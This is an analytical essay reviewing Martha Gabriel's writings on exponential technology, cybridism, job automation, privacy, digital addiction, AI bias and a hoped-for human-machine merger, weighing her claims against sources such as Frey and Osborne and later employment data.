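# Martha Gabriel on AI ethics, AI risks and living with machines

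## Who Martha Gabriel is, and her 2015 case for joining with machines

Martha Gabriel is a Brazilian engineer, futurist and author who teaches artificial intelligence (AI) to postgraduates at PUC-SP, the Catholic university of São Paulo, and lectures on technology to business audiences. Since at least 2015 she has written for professionals and the general public about how digital machines affect work and people, and whether humans and machines will become partners or rivals. An undated speaker biography, *Martha Gabriel*, lists an engineering degree from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), postgraduate study in marketing and design, a master's and a doctorate in arts from the University of São Paulo (USP), and futurist training at the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. She also writes columns for the Brazilian editions of MIT Sloan Management Review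 and MIT Technology Review.

Gabriel has long combined engineering and art. While she was still doing her master's at USP, the digital-art site Turbulence introduced her as a web artist, a lecturer and the technology director of a company called New Media Developers. She later moved into marketing. *Martha Gabriel*, a profile by the corporate-training firm CrossKnowledge, highlights her bestseller on marketing in the digital age and mentions keynotes at more than fifty conferences. By 2024, the software company Twilio's profile, also titled *Martha Gabriel*, described her as chief executive of FutureNOW Strategies and one of Brazil's most sought-after speakers. These profiles promote events and courses, so their superlatives count for little. But they do show that she speaks as an educator and professional keynote speaker to people who want career advice, and none of them lists any research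 on AI safety.

### The widening gap

Gabriel (2015), in *O futuro do trabalho* ("The future of work"), a thirteen-page essay in the São Paulo journal *Revista Arte 21*, starts from speed. New technologies have always made and unmade civilisations, she writes; the novelty is how fast they now do it. She gives two causes that feed each other. The internet connected people, who then innovated together and more quickly, and each generation of tools shortened the time needed to build the next. For the result she borrows a phrase, the "Era of Exponential Growth", from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, along with his illustration: thirty linear steps take you to thirty, thirty exponential steps to a billion. (The sum works if each step doubles the last total: 2^30 is about 1.07 billion.)

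In Gabriel's account, culture changes more slowly than technology, and biology more slowly than culture. She draws an exponential curve for technology and a straight line for the human brain, which lie together around the year 2000 and then separate. People are already uncomfortable with the present pace, and the gap will only grow. She says what happens to them depends on how they use technology. Merely having computers around makes nobody cleverer, but people who integrate the machines into their own physical and mental capacities do become more capable. She thinks they can extend the brain as fast as technology advances.

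The support for this is uneven. Gabriel based the chart on a Wikipedia article and an essay by Kurzweil, and she never gives a unit that could measure both brains and technology. Her evidence of acceleration is mostly the spread of phone apps. She writes that older technologies took decades to reach 50 million people, while WhatsApp and others can add that many in a month. But this measures adoption, which stops once everyone has the app.

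Gabriel has better evidence for the claim that tools enlarge the mind. She cites experiments, described by the French philosopher Pierre Lévy, in which people with pencil and paper solved logical problems in far more depth than people using their heads alone. She also cites a 2012 TED talk by Shyam Sankar about average people with computers outdoing brilliant people without them. These are good reasons to think that tools help, but her argument depends on the help growing as fast as the tools improve. People have to learn to direct a machine and to notice when it has gone wrong. Because brains and culture change slowly, part of the gap between people and machines may reopen even when they work together. She does not discuss that possibility.

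### Cibridismo, masters and slaves

She calls this merged state *cibridismo* (cybridism), a condition in which people's memory, abilities and identity extend across a biological body and digital technology. She treats the term as already in use and does not claim to have coined it.

Most of Gabriel's examples come from everyday life. She writes that people who keep their messages only in a webmail account such as Gmail probably feel incomplete, limited and uncomfortable when they lose their connection and need something stored there. People often keep their photographs only on Facebook or Instagram. They also remember where to look for a fact but forget the fact itself, the so-called Google effect, which she demonstrates by asking readers for the capital of Kazakhstan and whether they remembered it or searched for it. Her most extreme example is the brain-controlled exoskeleton of the Brazilian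 neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, which a young paraplegic used to kick a ball at the opening of the 2014 World Cup.

*Homo digitalis* is a human being who lives and acts through digital technology. Gabriel thinks this mixing of people and machines will let the brain's plasticity keep up with exponential technological change. She also thinks it prepares for a larger step, a "neocórtex coletivo global", or global collective neocortex (the neocortex is the part of the brain that handles reasoning and language). She does not explain how people would get from using webmail to sharing a neocortex.

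A second difficulty is that the exoskeleton gives a person an ability, while the mailbox and the forgotten capital are mostly cases of storage that has moved elsewhere, plus discomfort when it goes missing. Gabriel partly recognizes this, because she argues that cibridismo brings a cognitive revolution, the greatest since Gutenberg's press, but also a growing dependence on digital technology for getting by in the world at all.

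Gabriel's main warning is that dependence on technology divides society into people who absorb technologies and use them to their own advantage, becoming their "senhores" (masters), and people at the mercy of technology, its "escravos" (slaves). She writes that mastering technology has therefore stopped being an opportunity and become a necessity and a freedom. She also mentions physical and social drawbacks. Small children handle a tablet deftly but struggle to jump, dig or turn a somersault, and 42% of the young people in a Cisco survey said they would give up their sense of smell to keep the internet. She presents these as signs of change and does not weigh them against the gains. Her later book has a chapter on digital habits.

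### Obsolete skills and the 47% figure

Gabriel says digital technology is doing for the human brain what the steam engine did for human muscle. Place and time matter less, so work, study and leisure blend, much as the Italian sociologist Domenico De Masi had predicted. She wants firms to measure results instead of hours. Meanwhile, computers are learning to do repetitive tasks.

Digital technology also removes people and firms whose work is to stand between a producer and a customer. This is called technological disintermediation, and Gabriel's examples are the taxi app 99Taxi, Airbnb, Hotels.com and Tripadvisor. A teacher who only passes on content loses value, since any student can find the content, and an estate agent who only presents options will lose to an app that does it better. The prediction doesn't apply to teachers and agents who do more than that.

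Gabriel expects the old pyramid of jobs to turn into an hourglass, with many skilled, well-paid occupations at the top, many badly paid operational ones at the bottom and few in between. She adds that people at the top, like the sand in an hourglass, will fall unless they keep retraining. In her view, humans still have emotion, which computers cannot yet ("ainda") perform. That "yet" seems prudent after ChatGPT. She also argues that people now have to learn to ask questions, because schools taught them to answer and computers do that better.

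Gabriel's main evidence in this part of the essay is that 47% of jobs, she writes, have a high probability of being replaced by computers in the next 10 to 15 years. She credits the figure to Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014). Pew had asked technologists, analysts and interested members of the public a different question, whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who responded, 48% thought so and 52% did not, and Pew warned that the sample was not random and that the results represented only the respondents. Gabriel also credits Pew for a chart that gives each profession a probability of replacement, which a canvassing of opinion could not produce.

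The figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), a study by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. One of Pew's respondents, Stowe Boyd, mentions their work and rounds the result to "up to 50% of jobs", which may be why the two sources were confused. Frey and Osborne started with a US database that describes what workers in each occupation do. They took 70 occupations labelled by hand as automatable or not, and trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from nine features of the work, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. Then they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations. Those with a probability of automation above 0.7 formed the high-risk group, which held 47% of American employment in 2010. The classifier scored almost 0.9 at reproducing the hand-made labels, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is a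 check on whether the human judgements were consistent, but not on whether they were right.

Frey and Osborne describe the jobs in this group as "potentially automatable" over an unspecified period of "perhaps a decade or two", and say they do not try to estimate how many will actually disappear. Gabriel's sentence omits the country, gives a more definite date and presents a technical possibility almost as a forecast. Her reading has some basis, since Frey and Osborne also write that computers are likely to take over the high-probability occupations relatively soon. Yet in the same essay she urges readers to think for themselves because experts' studies arrive too late to be useful.

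The window she gave in 2015, 10 to 15 years ahead, opened in 2025. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of 4 to 5%. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers treat AI as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring. The US Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds a sharper effect among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, whose initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%.

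None of this is close to 47%. The test is imperfect because new hiring can hide losses in a net count of jobs, and because Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do. But Gabriel described the 47% as jobs likely to go within 15 years at most, and on that reading it looks much too high so far, though her 15 years run until 2030 and AI is improving fast.

Gabriel's hourglass picture of the job market has fared no better. It had some support in the source of her statistic, since Frey and Osborne describe a hollowing-out of middle-income work over the preceding decades. But they predicted that this trend would end, because the jobs their model rated most at risk were low-skill and low-wage. A consultancy forecast, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), similarly puts about 60% of growing employment in the top two fifths of the pay scale and more than 70%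 of declining employment in the bottom two. That would shrink the bottom of the job market, which in an hourglass is wide. The white-collar figures complicate both accounts. According to researchers quoted by Irwin and Brown, the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off, so the difficulty in 2026 may be getting into the well-paid work that Gabriel worried people would lose.

### Skill and ownership

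Against all of this Gabriel prescribes personal mastery. Does skill in using a tool give anyone control over it when somebody else owns it?

In Gabriel's first example, a skilled Gmail user can search and filter better and keep a backup, and the backup does make the user more independent. But Google still decides what the account costs, what happens to the data in it and whether the service continues. The problem is worse with the apps. Gabriel calls their effect disintermediation, but Airbnb and 99Taxi became the new intermediaries between hosts or drivers and their customers. Even the most capable driver in São Paulo works on terms that 99Taxi sets.

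Her baseball story supports the same conclusion, though she tells it for the opposite purpose. The Oakland Athletics, short of money, used statistics to assemble a competitive team from average players. All the big American clubs then adopted the method, and she writes that a team can no longer compete without it. Mastering the method was therefore an advantage only while it was rare, and once every club had done so, the richer clubs regained their advantage.

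This doesn't make her advice bad, since readers in 2015 could do a lot to learn to use Google well, even though they could do nothing about who owned it. But by using the words "masters" and "freedom", she promises readers control, when her advice can only help them become competent users.

Gabriel leaves out how ownership and politics shape the effects of automation, which the Pew Research Center report she cites does discuss. A law-firm partner told Pew that the owners of the robots would claim nearly everything the robots produced, while the public became less able to buy it. Robert Cannon, an internet-law expert, predicted an ownership class and a poor class. The programmer Seth Finkelstein argued that whether automation leads to job losses depends on the social structure around it, and called the matter "a political choice". Jason Pontin, then editor of MIT Technology Review, mentioned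 a guaranteed minimum income. Frey and Osborne also name regulation and political activism among the factors that will determine the pace of automation.

Gabriel addresses none of these people's concerns in her essay. She describes companies as employers stuck in the habits of the factory, and schools as places that teach answers. She does not mention legislators, regulators or the engineers who decide what a system will do before anyone can master it. In her account, technology arrives and individuals adapt by thinking critically, creating, collaborating and retraining. She kept her framework of exponential growth, cibridismo and disintermediation, and the contents pages of the second edition of *Você, Eu e os Robôs* (2021) list all three alongside privacy and ethics.

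## Privacy, digital addiction and ethics in "Você, eu e os robôs"

*Você, eu e os robôs* ("You, me and the robots") is Gabriel's guide to digital life for general readers. It covers surveillance, distraction, addiction and ethics, most of which she had passed over in 2015. The book was a finalist for the Jabuti, Brazil's most traditional literary prize, according to a review by Ketilin Pedro, who teaches education in Bauru, and a speaker biography on the events site 4.events. Neither source gives the year or the category.

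Pedro dates the book to 2019, but it is older. *Ciberexistência* (Vilalta, 2018), which its journal received in April 2018 and accepted that June, quotes the book with page numbers. *Estratégias de lançamento de livros em um mundo pandêmico (2020-2022)* (Ferreira and Moreira, 2023), a study of how Gabriel launched her books, also gives 2018. Pedro and Vilalta quote the same sentence from page 240, so Pedro probably had a reprint.

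The first edition had 280 pages, 18 chapters and the subtitle "a small manual of the digital world". Gabriel finished updating the second in March 2021 and launched it online that April, with 284 pages, 17 chapters and a new subtitle, "how to become the digital professional of the future". The subtitle's focus moved from the digital world to the reader's career, but the contents seem to have changed less. In the second edition, Gabriel still gives only one chapter mainly to the future of work, and about sixty pages to privacy, security, addiction and ethics.

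### From "they" to "we"

Pedro lists the three parts of the first edition as "We, the human humans: you and I", "They: technology + computers + machines + robots" and "We: humans + technologies". In the second edition, Gabriel keeps the order but renames them "You and I: the humans", "They: the rise of digital beings" and "We: the hybrid future", the last with "humans + digital beings" in brackets. In both editions, machines are "they" in the second part and become part of "we" in the third, so the structure presents rivalry as a stage on the way to partnership.

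The new names matter, though, because they replace a list of equipment with "beings" that rise. A being is easier than a computer to imagine as a partner, but also as a rival. The title also mentions only you, me and the robots, leaving out the companies that build and own the robots. Gabriel brings those companies in only when she discusses power.

About a dozen headings in the second edition contain the word "versus", and only one of these sets humans against machines. The rest are mostly conflicts within human life, such as distraction versus focus or power versus responsibility. Judging by her headings, Gabriel worries more about how people use technology than about what machines might do to them.

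### Privacy and surveillance

Gabriel defines privacy as selective disclosure, meaning that people choose what to reveal depending on the setting. The company Voitto explains her reasoning in a summary of the book's first edition. To disclose selectively, people need some control over the setting they are in. This is fairly easy offline, where people can see whether they are in a church or at a party. Two people chatting on a social network are in different physical settings but share a digital one, and they can't easily know who else is there. The network also records what they write and may spread it to thousands of people. In Voitto's paraphrase, Gabriel concludes that the digital world is a paradise for the proliferation of data and totally unfavourable to privacy.

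In a passage that Pedro quotes, Gabriel writes that every action online can have good or bad consequences. She advises people to think carefully about what they publish in each environment, just as they already think about what to say at home, at the club, at school, in church or at work.

This is sensible advice about an angry comment or an embarrassing photograph, but it fits badly with her own definition. People manage in church because they can see where they are. On her account, people online often cannot tell what setting they are in or who is listening, so the judgement she recommends is very hard to make there.

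The advice also covers only a small part of the data people give away. Pedro reports Gabriel's view that people are now connected in the sense of *ser*, the Portuguese verb "to be" for lasting states, and no longer just in the sense of *estar*, the one for passing states. If connection is a lasting condition, much of the data will come from activity people don't think of as publishing. João Francisco Raposo (2018), of the University of São Paulo, describes an already lucrative market in personal data, built on what people like, post, visit or watch online. Even people who never post can supply this data through what they visit and watch.

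In passages that Vilalta quotes from the first edition, Gabriel writes that the internet of things uses every type of sensor to capture data, much as the human senses do, and that people, animals, objects and places could all become part of it. Being careful about what to publish does not protect a person from being recorded by a camera in the street.

Gabriel covers these subjects in two chapters of the second edition. One, on "freedom versus privacy", begins with a section called "Sociedade de controle" (society of control). The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze used that phrase for societies that govern people by tracking them continuously, rather than by confining them in schools, factories and prisons as earlier societies did. The other chapter covers digital reputation ("footprints, trails and shadows"), lying online, digital crime and biohacking.

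About half of the chapter on control is a section called "Privacidade e controle dos indivíduos". In Portuguese, "controle dos indivíduos" can mean control by individuals or over them. Gabriel's advice about publishing helps individuals exercise control, but the data market that Raposo describes is a case of control over them.

### Overload, filters and fake news

In another passage that Pedro quotes, Gabriel welcomes the growth of information because it gives everyone a voice and access. She also says that the more information there is, the harder people must work to make sense of it, until they are overloaded. Voitto's summary of Gabriel adds that when everybody gains a voice at once, each voice counts for less, being heard gets harder, and centralised structures of power return.

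Together, these two points explain why filters matter. People who cannot read everything need something to choose for them, and whoever runs the filter has a large say in who is heard. This goes slightly further than either passage, but Gabriel discusses the related topics in consecutive chapters. The chapter on power covers social networks and their filters, and the next, on focus, covers the attention economy (the competition for people's limited attention), search engines, information filters, the fear of missing out and decision fatigue.

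The book discusses fake news in the chapter on ethics, after a section on power and responsibility and long after it discusses the filters that help spread false stories. This placement has some logic, since people share false stories and can be blamed for it. But a reader who takes fake news as a lesson in personal honesty may miss the role of a system that selects stories for the attention they attract.

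Vilalta illustrates the scale of the problem with a figure from the first edition. In 2015, Latin Americans consumed an average of 765 minutes of media a day, almost 13 hours, more than half of it digital. The total includes television, radio, print, cinema and billboards, and may well count some minutes twice, because people look at their phones with the television on. Ferreira and Moreira put Brazilians' time online alone at 9 hours 15 minutes a day in 2023, second only to South Africans'. Both figures measure exposure and can't show that anyone was manipulated.

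### Habits, addictions and health

Gabriel's chapter on digital behaviour is twenty pages long, the longest in the book's part on humans. It begins with a section on habits versus addictions, then covers real-time information, self-exposure, media use and multitasking.

Clinicians do make this distinction. In O Jacaré's *Vício em tecnologia pode ser falta de educação digital* (2025), the psychologist Anna Lucia Spear King says that spending most of the day connected is not necessarily a pathological addiction, and may just reflect a poor education in using technology. King is a founder of Instituto Delete, which has studied digital dependence at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro's psychiatry institute since 2013. This is one clinician's opinion, but if she is right, it supports the kind of remedy Gabriel favours, because people can learn better habits, while an addiction may need treatment.

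Gabriel's health claims are less well supported. According to Pedro, she cites studies that found that using several social networks may raise the risk of depression, that young people are more likely to have memory problems, and that depression and anxiety are increasing. Pedro takes these findings as signs that the technological environment is compromising people's sustainability as human beings. Pedro's review doesn't name the studies or describe their samples or methods.

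As Pedro reports them, these findings do not establish that technology is the cause. If people who use many networks are more often depressed, the networks may be harming them. But lonely or depressed people may also open more accounts in search of company, or something else, such as losing a job, may lead to both. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to follow the same people over time to see which came first, or ask a randomly chosen group to cut down and compare it with a group that doesn't. A general rise in depression and anxiety is even weaker evidence, because much else changed in the same years.

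The memory claim also needs to define what counts as a memory problem. A study could count the Google effect from Gabriel's 2015 essay, where people remember only where to look a fact up, as one. She would then have to decide whether the effect extends the mind or damages it, which probably depends on whether people can still remember things when they need to.

### The ethics chapter and the singularity

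Gabriel puts her ethics chapter at the end of the part about humans, before the chapters on AI and robotics. It starts with morals and ethics as the "body and soul" of human behaviour, then covers ethics in the "post-digital" age, power versus responsibility, and post-truth and fake news. A reader interested in who is responsible for a machine's decision would look in the last two sections, "Ethics in the age of machines" and "Ethics: humans versus machines", which fill at most five pages between them. The AI chapter covers the history, definition, levels and methods of the field, and none of its headings mentions safety or ethics. This arrangement presents ethics primarily as a matter of how people behave.

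In the closing chapters, after a chapter on jobs and skills, Gabriel spends about two pages on the technological singularity, which she describes as the point when AI reaches human level and the future stops being predictable. She then discusses "Homo whateverus" and Society 5.0, a Japanese government vision of a society that merges physical and digital space.

The Voitto summary of Gabriel's first edition describes two routes into this future. In one, people combine their DNA with the binary code of computers. In the other, improvement accelerates until the world leaves material existence behind and enters a state of superintelligence. After that, the only thing anyone can predict is that humanity will have entered a new era.

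In a passage that Vilalta quotes, Gabriel writes that the online world will soon connect directly to the human brain, but the biology is much less settled than her confident tone suggests. Vilalta calls this the most speculative part of Gabriel's picture and identifies Nicolelis, the neuroscientist behind the exoskeleton in Gabriel's 2015 essay, as an opponent. Nicolelis expects networks of brains but flatly denies that anyone will be able to download a personality. He also co-wrote a book disputing the theories of Kurzweil, Gabriel's source on exponential growth. Two of Gabriel's main authorities therefore disagree about whether a computer could reproduce what a brain does.

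Voitto's account also treats superintelligence only as a limit on prediction. It doesn't cover what such a system would aim at or whether people could correct it, and a happy "we" depends on both. A machine whose aims conflict with people's would not be their partner, and if people can't predict what a superintelligence will do, they have little reason to assume its aims are compatible with theirs.

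### The only weapon

Gabriel's remedy is four skills, which Pedro lists as critical thinking, creativity, human and technological connections, and resilience. People should apply them to activities that call for emotion, ethics and empathy. On the last pages she writes that the only certainty left is that nothing is certain. Preparing to embrace change and technology, without prejudice or attachment to the past, is "a única arma" (the only weapon) people have to beat the digital revolution.

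The metaphor is odd, since she tells people to embrace what they are supposed to defeat. It also makes her first skill, critical thinking, harder to use. Someone who thinks critically about a technology may decide to refuse it, and can look to the past for reasons. Pedro says that Gabriel also ends by asking readers to evaluate digital resources critically, so she can't want them to accept everything, but she doesn't indicate when they should refuse.

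The four skills work best against bad habits and overload, which a person can reduce by acting differently. They help somewhat with fake news, because a careful reader can check a story but has little influence over which stories appear. They help least with surveillance built into a service, since the service collects the same data from a resilient, creative user as from anyone else.

Vilalta takes this objection furthest, using Gabriel's own vocabulary. He traces the "ci" in *cíbrido*, a person in the state of cibridismo, to cybernetics, the science of control and communication, which is named after a Greek word for a pilot or for government. He argues that others can therefore steer a cíbrido. He thinks that whether to have a Facebook account is the wrong dilemma, because people were trying to prove that their lives are real by collecting likes before Facebook existed and will continue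 after it is gone. Anyone who wants to protest against digital control must also do so digitally to be heard. Gabriel's own practice supports this in a small way. She launched the second edition during the pandemic on YouTube, which belongs to Google, and Ferreira and Moreira estimate that each of her YouTube launches drew about a thousand people.

Gabriel partly answers this in the book, where, unlike in the 2015 essay, she asks who owns the tools. As Voitto summarises her argument, the hyperconnected world both spreads power and concentrates it. A few giant companies control the equipment and software that carry the world's information, and they buy up emerging rivals until a monopoly forms. She asks what people would do if WhatsApp, Instagram and Google stopped working, where their information is stored, and "who owns what". This is a much better diagnosis of the problem than the essay's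 description of masters and slaves.

Gabriel recommends understanding how technology shifts the flows of power, which she writes gives a more adequate view of the social and economic scene. In the second edition, she calls the movement between distribution and centralisation a "yo-yo effect", or a pendulum. Her example in Voitto's summary is Uber, which gave passengers more power, while the same technology gave taxi drivers new ways to organise against the company. But a pendulum swings back on its own, and a company that buys its challengers can prevent power from shifting back. If her account of monopoly is right, someone outside the market has to intervene.

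Vilalta is no more practical on this point, since he ends by calling for "other fictions" of digital existence. A law that limits what companies may collect would protect users whether or not they were careful. Brazil passed its general data protection law in August 2018, shortly after the first edition came out, and most of it took effect in September 2020, six months before Gabriel finished updating the second. The law does not appear in any of the second edition's headings.

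## Bias, responsible AI and the hybrid world in her 2022 book

The law does appear in a heading of Gabriel's next book, in a chapter on the ethics of machines. *Inteligência artificial* (Gabriel, 2022) is a beginner's book of fewer than 130 pages that goes "do zero ao metaverso" (from zero to the metaverse). It begins with the history of AI, then explains how AI works and what can go wrong, and ends with the metaverse, an environment that mixes the physical and digital worlds.

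In *Inteligência artificial* (2026), a review named after the book, Carlos Almeida summarises Gabriel's argument with page references. Almeida is an auditor at Brazil's federal court of accounts and has doctorates in administration and maritime studies. He recommends the book to newcomers and praises it as current, clear and simple.

Almeida dates the book to 2024, but the 2024 book is almost certainly an unrevised reprint. The publisher closed the text on 27 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. Almeida's copy has the same ISBN as the first edition, and publishers normally give a revised edition a new one. His page references also match the 2022 contents page, from the singularity on page 63 to the ethics chapter on pages 105 to 118, and new material on chatbots would probably have shifted them. The publisher had already reprinted *Você, eu e os robôs* in 2023 without changing its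 2021 closing date.

Gabriel knew about language models and has a short section on "GPT-3 and the human brain". OpenAI released GPT-3, a text generator, in 2020 and later developed it into the model behind ChatGPT. Still, Almeida's praise for the book as current deserves less weight, because he counts the metaverse among the things that make it current and never mentions ChatGPT.

### Mind, body and soul

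Gabriel treats intelligence as something both natural and artificial beings can have. She defines it as a system's capacity to process flows of information, learn and modify itself to solve problems or reach particular goals. She then describes AI as if it were a person. Its mind is the software that learns from data, its body is the robot or other device through which it acts, and its "alma" (soul) is safety, morals and ethics.

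In *Você, eu e os robôs*, she had used "body and soul" to describe morals and ethics in human behaviour. In her 2022 book she gives the machine a soul too, which moves part of the ethical problem from the people who use a system to the people who design it. This is an advance on her 2015 essay, which left designers out.

A drawback of the metaphor is that "soul" suggests a conscience inside the machine, or a component that engineers can add once the mind and body are finished. In practice, engineers largely determine how a system will treat people when they choose its data and goals, which in Gabriel's scheme is part of building the mind.

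The soul chapter has three sections. The first, on "robust and efficient" AI, is about a page long, and the second, on explainable AI, is shorter. As the terms are generally used, a robust system keeps working properly when its inputs are unusual or somebody attacks it, and an explainable one lets people find out why it produced a given result. Neither quality makes a system fair. A bank's software could refuse every applicant from one neighbourhood without malfunctioning and give an accurate explanation each time, though the explanation would at least give the applicants something to contest.

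The third section, on "ethical, moral and legal AI", fills the remaining eleven or so pages. According to Almeida, Gabriel places this whole subject within responsible AI, the field that aims to keep AI solutions always centred on people. He adds that her approach is mainly negative, concentrating on what AI must not do.

### Three sources of bias

Gabriel holds that AI must, above all, not be biased. She distinguishes three sources of bias. Data bias comes from the quality of the input data. Algorithmic bias comes from how the system processes that data, which leads to results that stray from the objective. Human bias comes from developers, whose preferences and beliefs influence the programming.

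An invented example, not one of Gabriel's, shows how these differ. A company trains software to rank applicants for engineering jobs, using the records of 1,000 engineers it has employed and assessed, 900 of them men.

Data bias appears when software learns from past assessments that were unfair. If managers habitually gave women lower marks for the same work, software that learns to predict those marks will rank women lower. Deleting the applicants' sex from the files doesn't solve this, because the software can pick up the same pattern from a girls' school or a women's football team on a CV.

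Even if the company corrects the marks, the software can still go wrong when its programmers tell it to get as many of the 1,000 cases right as possible. It might then judge 95% of the men correctly and only 70% of the women, for an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. That looks excellent because women make up only a tenth of the total. If the programmers gave the two groups equal weight, the score would fall to 82.5% and they would notice the problem. This is algorithmic bias, although the shortage of women in the data contributes to it.

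Human bias can remain even when the records are accurate and the software processes them correctly. The developers have to decide what a good engineer is, and they might choose somebody who never took more than two weeks' leave. The software would then mark down mothers, and the developers may not see their criterion as prejudiced. The textbook chapter *Questões éticas em IA e PLN* points out that the people who develop such systems always belong to a particular cultural and moral context.

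The example also shows a weakness in Gabriel's definitions. If algorithmic bias means straying from the objective, a system that achieves an unfair objective isn't biased. Its fairness then depends on whoever sets the objective, and she says this is the developer. But developers usually build what a client has ordered, and here the employer would be at least as responsible for the rule about leave.

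Better data and fairer calculations can't correct that rule. Someone has to be able to challenge it, preferably someone who neither wrote it nor benefits from it. Toranzo (2025), in *Algoritmos de IA tendem a reproduzir discriminações enraizadas na sociedade*, describes research by an undergraduate at Insper, a São Paulo college, who similarly concluded that governance matters for detecting and reducing biases, such as gender bias, in AI systems' decisions.

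### The amplification of risks

Under the heading "technological amplification of risks", Gabriel discusses what happens when all three biases occur together. Her examples are social media, facial recognition, deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or sound of real people), voice interfaces and brain-computer interfaces.

Biased systems amplify prejudice mostly through scale. Applicants turned away by a prejudiced recruiter at one company can try another, but if a hundred companies buy the same biased software, all of them may reject the same people. According to a paper on the website of Brazil's Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, traditional systems may affect individuals or specific groups, while deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, can affect millions of people at once through digital platforms and recommendation systems.

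Facial recognition illustrates the argument well. If a system recognises some people's faces less accurately than others', it has the same flaw everywhere it is installed.

Deepfakes are hard to treat as a problem of bias, because they do the most harm when the software works perfectly, and nobody would be safer if it imitated all faces equally well. The technology makes impersonation, an old offence, easy and convincing. Brazil's data protection authority, in a technical report on gov.br, treats deepfakes as a personal data issue, which seems closer to the problem.

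Some of her other cases involve both bias and intrusion. A voice assistant that understands São Paulo accents better than north-eastern ones is biased, and training it on a fairer set of recordings would improve it. But if it also stores what people say at home, better recognition gives it more to store. Restraining an intrusive system is a different task from improving a biased one, and by putting both under amplified bias, Gabriel makes intrusion look more like bias than it is.

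They also raise a problem for her definition of responsible AI as "centred on the human being". Deepfake software serves the person making the deepfake well, and hiring software can be centred on either the employer or the applicant. The definition gives designers little guidance until somebody specifies which human being AI should be centred on and what to do when people's interests conflict.

### The Moral Machine

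On the chapter's last page, Gabriel discusses the Moral Machine, a website that makes such conflicts explicit. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched it in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The groups differ in size, age, sex and social status, and in whether they are crossing legally. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million of these choices. In a passage that Almeida quotes, Gabriel writes that the project shows how complex some solutions for reconciling ethical questions are.

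The project has attracted strong criticism. Almeida cites an article by Furey and Hill (2021) whose title calls it "a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars", though he doesn't discuss the objection. A roadblock could arise because someone who has just spent ten minutes deciding whom a car should kill may come to fear the car, although such choices are extremely rare on real roads. For most passengers and pedestrians, it matters much more whether the car crashes less often than a human driver.

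Gabriel's own account of bias suggests another objection. The Moral Machine's volunteers were disproportionately young, male and educated, so the data are skewed. Their answers are useful evidence of what they prefer, but can't establish what a car ought to do. On average, the volunteers preferred to spare people of higher social status, and engineers who took their answers as instructions would build that prejudice into the car.

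It also gives a misleading picture of where machines make moral decisions. No dilemma arises while the hiring software sorts CVs, because the developers made the moral choice months earlier, when they decided how to define a good engineer.

### The hybrid world

In Gabriel's 2022 book, the "we" of her earlier book becomes the "mundo híbrido" (hybrid world), in which humans and AI live together permanently and merge harmoniously. She approaches this idea through the history of AI, whose two main schools were symbolism, based on logic and mathematics, and connectionism, modelled on the brain. According to Almeida's summary, Gabriel says that the two schools are now merging, and that humans and AI are merging as well. But combining two engineering methods doesn't show that people and machines will combine.

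In her main argument, Gabriel contrasts AI with earlier industrial revolutions, when the steam engine and then the combustion engine completely overtook animals as a source of power. She thinks AI will not overtake people in the same way, because the human brain has unmatched qualities, so the two will keep developing together. This is why she says the story of AI has a beginning and a middle but no end.

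The contrast is less reassuring than it seems, because horses had unmatched qualities too. They could feed themselves on grass, reproduce and find their own way home, and no engine has ever done all three. People still replaced them, because engines did the work they wanted for less money. Gabriel's argument therefore succeeds only if the partnership needs the brain's special qualities enough for people to pay for them.

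Almeida doesn't say which qualities she has in mind. They can't simply be intelligence as she defines it, because her definition covers any system that processes information, learns and modifies itself. She also accepts that the brain is not always the better thinker, for example when there is a lot of information to process.

The claim is hard to reconcile with two topics she covers soon afterwards. On page 59 she begins a section on the levels of AI, from narrow through general to superintelligence, the usual name for AI that far exceeds human ability. If AI can never overtake the brain, it can't reach that last level. On page 63 she turns to the technological singularity, a term she takes from mathematics and physics, where, as she explains it, a singularity is the point at which a function stops behaving as expected. If the future becomes unpredictable once AI reaches human level, she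 can't also predict that humans and AI will go on developing in harmony after that.

Gabriel's position would be consistent if she includes superintelligence only because textbooks do, without expecting it. It would also be consistent if the qualities she thinks machines can't match are things like consciousness and feeling, which a machine might lack while still outperforming people at every task. But those qualities would protect people's dignity more than their jobs or their control over events.

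The way out closest to her earlier work is cibridismo, in which people keep up with AI by absorbing it. But then the brain no longer needs to be unmatched, since the machine half can supply the growth. As that growth continues, it also becomes harder to say what the human half contributes. Gabriel has kept the idea of a merger since ChatGPT's release. In *Inteligência artificial e a comunicação sem limites* (Gabriel, 2024), she writes of a linguistic "symbiosis" with machines that often speak human languages better than people do.

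### "And" instead of "or"

She put the same idea more simply in an interview at the ME B2B Summit, a business event run by the Brazilian company Mercado Eletrônico. The interview probably dates from 2021 or 2022, close to the book. The company's write-up is undated, but it refers to the pandemic and calls the metaverse "the hottest subject of the year". The summit's second edition took place in 2019 (Mercado Eletrônico, 2019) and its fifth in October 2023, according to a news list on Mercado Eletrônico's *How can blockchain impact supply chains?*.

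Mercado Eletrônico paraphrases Gabriel as saying that the age of "or" has given way to the age of "and". A business has to be fast, efficient and cheap, and innovation involves both technology and people. People with behavioural skills, which are hard to automate, are standing out in the job market. She recommends outlining at least three positive and three negative scenarios, and mentions that some places with a strong technological culture score lower on well-being than less developed countries.

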